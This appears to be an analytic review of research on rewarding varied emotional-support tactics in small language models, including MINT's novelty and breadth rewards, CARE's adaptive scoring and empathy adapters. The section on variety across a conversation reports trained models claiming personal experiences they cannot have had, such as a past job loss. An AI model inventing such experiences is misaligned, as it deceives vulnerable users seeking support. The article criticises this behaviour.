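Suppose the previous turn contained two validations and two pieces of advice. Those two tactics each have a share of 2.1/5, or 0.42, and the other eight each have 0.1/5, or 0.02. If the next turn repeats the mix, every fraction in the novelty formula is 1 and the score is zero. If the next turn has two questions and two reappraisals, those tactics each add 0.42 × ln 21, while validation and advice each subtract 0.02 × ln 21. The score is then 0.80 × ln 21, or about 2.44.

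| Next turn | Novelty | Breadth |
|---|---|---|
| Two validations, two pieces of advice | 0 | 1.35 |
| One validation, one piece of advice, one question, one reappraisal | 0.77 | 1.80 |
| Two questions, two reappraisals | 2.44 | 1.35 |
| One of each of the ten tactics | 1.00 | 2.30 |

Breadth is the same for a complete repeat and a complete change, and is highest for a reply that includes everything. Novelty also has a weakness, because it compares a reply only with the previous turn. A model that kept alternating between validating with advice and questioning with reappraisal would score 2.44 every time, although a user could soon predict its next reply.

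MINT rescales quality and novelty so that each runs from 0 to 1 within a group of eight replies, then adds them. It reduces the total for replies longer than 200 tokens and penalises any that display tactic labels. Adding the scores can reward variety that isn't supportive, although Zhan and colleagues say that variety earns credit only when it is supportive. For example, if the least empathic of the eight replies is also the most novel, it scores 0 for quality and 1 for novelty. The most empathic reply gets the same total if it is the least novel.

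### Results on 315 turns

The researchers trained versions of Qwen3 with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters and tested them on 315 supporter turns from the 50 conversations in which people consoled an AI playing someone in trouble. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, rated each reply from 1 to 5 on three merits (validating, encouraging the person to say more, and showing understanding) and three faults (unsolicited advice, self-focus, and dismissing feelings). The empathy score below combines all six ratings, with the fault ratings reversed.

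| Method | Empathy, 1.7B | Tactics per reply, 1.7B | Stickiness, 1.7B | Empathy, 4B | Tactics per reply, 4B | Stickiness, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request for empathy | 3.60 | 4.49 | 0.51 | 3.75 | 4.65 | 0.57 |
| Prompt listing the tactics and those already used | 3.89 | 3.63 | 0.40 | 3.78 | 4.54 | 0.40 |
| Training on quality alone | 4.42 | 6.43 | 0.65 | 4.62 | 6.58 | 0.67 |
| Quality and varied tokens | 4.38 | 5.85 | 0.63 | 4.58 | 5.57 | 0.57 |
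| Quality and novelty (the best MINT version) | 4.54 | 5.04 | 0.51 | 4.67 | 4.67 | 0.42 |
| Quality and breadth | 3.56 | 8.57 | 0.86 | 3.49 | 8.83 | 0.86 |
| Quality, novelty and breadth | 4.25 | 6.77 | 0.64 | 4.08 | 7.73 | 0.72 |

Compared with the plain request, the best MINT version raised the overall empathy score by an average of 25.3 percent. Training on quality alone raised it by about 23 percent, so novelty added little to that score. But novelty did reduce unsolicited advice, on which the 4B model scored 2.01 with the plain request, 1.73 after training on quality alone and 1.11 after MINT.

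Stickiness fell by 26.3 percent in the 4B model and stayed the same in the smaller one. Choosing 4.7 tactics per reply at random would give a stickiness of 0.47. The 4B model was above that level before MINT (0.57) and below it afterwards (0.42), with almost the same number of tactics per reply, so it had learned to avoid recent tactics. The smaller model used more tactics after MINT, which by chance alone should have raised its stickiness from about 0.45 to 0.50, so its unchanged score may hide a slight improvement. The high stickiness after training on quality alone is almost exactly what choosing 6.4 to 6.6 tactics at random would produce.

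The token-level method rewarded the model for spreading its probability over more possible next tokens. With it, the 4B model's stickiness was 0.57, no better than with the plain request. To get more varied tactics, a developer therefore has to reward variety in the tactics themselves.

Rewarding breadth backfired. Replies contained almost nine of the ten tactics, and the 4B model's self-focus score rose from 1.08 to 4.23. A model that uses nearly every tactic can hardly avoid telling stories about itself. Combining fewer tactics may still help. In *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations*, human judges ranked systems that could use several strategies in a turn above one limited to a single strategy, although some of the gain came from other changes to the systems. Those systems were free to combine strategies, while the breadth reward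 pushed MINT's models to do so every time.

MINT beat all the other methods on empathy but, contrary to the paper's abstract, not on stickiness. The prompt that listed the tactics already used brought stickiness down to 0.40 in both models. Such a reminder before each reply may work better than the general request for a balanced mix that Gong and colleagues gave dialogue generators. The prompted replies scored much lower for empathy than MINT's, but they were also less than half as long, and the study did not compare replies of equal length.

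### Variety across a whole conversation

MINT's stickiness scores show whether a model repeats a human supporter's tactics, not whether it repeats its own. Each test reply followed the supporter's previous turn, and the paper's worked examples calculate stickiness by comparing the two. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that their models never had to respond to a conversation shaped by their own replies. They kept the supporter's turns because the person in trouble had been answering them, and that person's next message might make no sense after a different reply.

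A model can differ from a person every time and still use the same tactics in each of its own replies. Zhan and colleagues' project page has three example conversations, each with three MINT turns and a label for every tactic. Across these examples, 38 of 47 tactics (81 percent) reappear in the next MINT turn, compared with 18 of 24 (75 percent) for the untrained model in the same conversations. The MINT turns use 7.6 tactics on average, so heavy overlap is almost unavoidable. Three hand-picked examples can't overturn the main results, especially as the average test reply used far fewer tactics, but they show why the method needs a test in which the model continues from its own turns.

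In all three conversations, the MINT model also claims experiences it can't have had. It tells someone who has just lost a job that "a few years back, I faced a similar loss". In another conversation, it says it has felt unseen in its own career, and the labelling program marks this as paraphrasing. The judge's self-focus scores suggest that the best MINT version rarely invents such experiences. Still, a developer using the method would be wise to remove self-disclosure from the list of rewarded tactics, or at least to penalise invented stories.

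### Offsetting narrow source material

MINT gives some evidence that narrow source material does not have to produce a narrow model. Chatbots wrote every supporter turn in the training conversations, and other models wrote the replies behind the quality scores. The 4B model had a stickiness of 0.67 without the novelty reward and 0.42 with it. Both versions used the same conversations and quality scores, so the training objective accounts for the difference.

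The comparison is less informative about fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate the chatbots' turns, whereas MINT uses them as examples to avoid. A developer could combine the two by fine-tuning on generated dialogue first and then rewarding novelty, but Zhan and colleagues didn't test that order. Reinforcement learning also works only with replies that the model already produces sometimes. If fine-tuning had removed a tactic completely, none of the eight replies would contain it, so the reward couldn't strengthen it. Restoring the tactic might then require human dialogue or text from a teacher model with different tendencies.

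### Variety and what the person needs

A good supporter sometimes repeats a tactic. Someone who has lost a promotion to a colleague may want to answer "How did you find out?" and then "What did your manager say?" MINT gives the second question a low novelty score, even if the person is glad to keep talking. It would give a higher score to a change of tactic, even one that interrupts them.

Validation, paraphrasing and questions also raise the empathy score, while unsolicited advice and talking about oneself lower it. Many counsellors would agree with these criteria, but a friend who says "Same thing happened to me" and offers to bring food would score badly. After MINT, both models averaged above 4.8 out of 5 for encouraging the person to say more, so nearly every reply must have invited the user to open up. That may be better than constant advice, but it could become just as uniform.

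The judge's ratings agreed with those of communication experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. However, experts may not agree with the person receiving the support. Kumar and colleagues compared experts' and crowdworkers' ratings of another set of messages with the recipients' own ratings. On most scales, crowdworkers agreed with the recipients more than experts did, with a median agreement of 0.33 compared with 0.11, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The researchers suspect that crowdworkers and recipients may both rate too generously, which would inflate their agreement. Either way, a high score from a judge that rates like an expert is weak evidence that users would feel better supported, and no users rated MINT's replies.

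The experiment was also limited to English and to two models far smaller than the leading chatbots of 2026. Even if MINT worked equally well in other languages and on larger models, it wouldn't necessarily widen cultural range, because it rewards a model for varying its tactics from one turn to the next but not for treating two people differently. An American and a Japanese user could receive the same sequence of validation, question and reappraisal, in the same effusive tone. The ten tactics don't cover tone or silence, so the novelty score can't reward a model for being more reserved.

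### Rewarding a fit with the moment

*Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes CARE, a method that rewards replies for how well they fit the conversation instead of for novelty. For every turn, a model writes a new scoring sheet that weights three aims: understanding the situation, validating the feelings and helping the person move forward. Each aim has specific criteria. For a user facing a possible breakup, the weights were 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Another model then scores the possible replies against the sheet.

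The researchers trained the first model on conversations from ESConv and MINT's training set, then on about 2,800 pairs of chatbot replies that people had compared. The model learned to put most weight on feelings early in a conversation and to shift towards understanding at around the eighth turn.

The researchers replaced the original rewards in two earlier training methods, RLVER and MICA, with CARE. Fifteen people with backgrounds related to psychology chose the best of three replies without knowing their source. They picked the CARE version of RLVER 51.5 percent of the time, the original RLVER 24.6 percent and MICA 23.9 percent. On a benchmark with simulated users, the same CARE model scored 91.4 out of 100. The score fell to 64.2 when the three weights were always equal and to 41.6 when the specific criteria never changed. Simulated users can't show how real people would respond, but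 these large drops suggest that much of the benefit came from adapting the weights and criteria to the moment.

Huang and colleagues also ran MINT's labelling program on the replies and found that the CARE version of MICA paraphrased less and used more questions, reappraisal, information and encouragement. They didn't measure stickiness or compare CARE with MINT, so it is unclear which produces more variety. Variety is better justified under CARE, though, because a new tactic earns credit only if it meets a criterion on the scoring sheet.

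### Personas in generated dialogue

Another option is to make the training dialogue itself more varied. Wu and colleagues had three models continue ESConv conversations, once with a description of the seeker's personality and communication style and once without. Personas had given generated seekers a wider range of personalities, but they narrowed the range of tactics the supporters used. The table converts the reported shares of eight strategies into effective numbers, using the collision formula from the fine-tuning experiments.

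| Model | Effective strategies without persona traits | Effective strategies with persona traits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7.1 | 4.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.0 | 6.5 |

With persona traits, GPT-4o mini's supporters asked more questions (27 percent of strategies, up from 16) and gave more reassurance (30 percent, up from 21). They paraphrased less and told far fewer personal stories. Those stories were invented, so losing them matters little. Leaving out self-disclosure removes most of the decline for Claude, but GPT-4o mini's range still falls, from 6.2 effective strategies to 4.5. A developer who checked only how varied the seekers were would miss this narrowing.

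Ten students compared 50 pairs of these dialogues. They preferred the version with persona traits 39 percent of the time and the other version 34 percent of the time, and rated the rest as ties. That is a small difference for such a small sample. The narrower mix may have suited the seekers a little better, or the judges may have had no real preference.

### Adapters for different tasks

Shayegani, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *From Measurement to Expertise*, trained a separate style for each kind of situation. They began with 672 conversations between 109 people and a chatbot. People stated beforehand how much empathy they wanted and afterwards how much they had perceived. They wanted much more empathy in a distressing situation than when learning a skill. The researchers sorted the conversations into four groups of tasks and trained an adapter (a small set of extra weights that changes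 how the main model replies) for each group.

The adapters learned largely from model-written dialogue. GPT-4o wrote the opening messages, Llama 3 continued both sides of the conversation, and GPT-4o rewrote the chatbot's turns to fit the style that two of the researchers had designed for each group. Generated dialogue can therefore teach a model to respond differently to different situations, if developers deliberately build those differences into it.

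With the adapters, the average gap between desired and perceived empathy fell from 0.49 to 0.12. Shayegani and colleagues report an average reduction of 72.66 percent across tasks. They also found that the adapters maintained their style better in long conversations than a written instruction did. But no users tried the adapted chatbots. The researchers' own scoring model predicted the "perceived" empathy after training, and its predictions correlated at only 0.43 with real users' ratings.

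Each task has its own adapter, so the style changes only between tasks. Someone who is grieving, someone with a family quarrel and someone with an awkward social problem would all get the same adapter, whether they wanted questions, advice or company. The same method could produce adapters for different kinds of people, but developers would first need conversations in which users had said how they like to be comforted.
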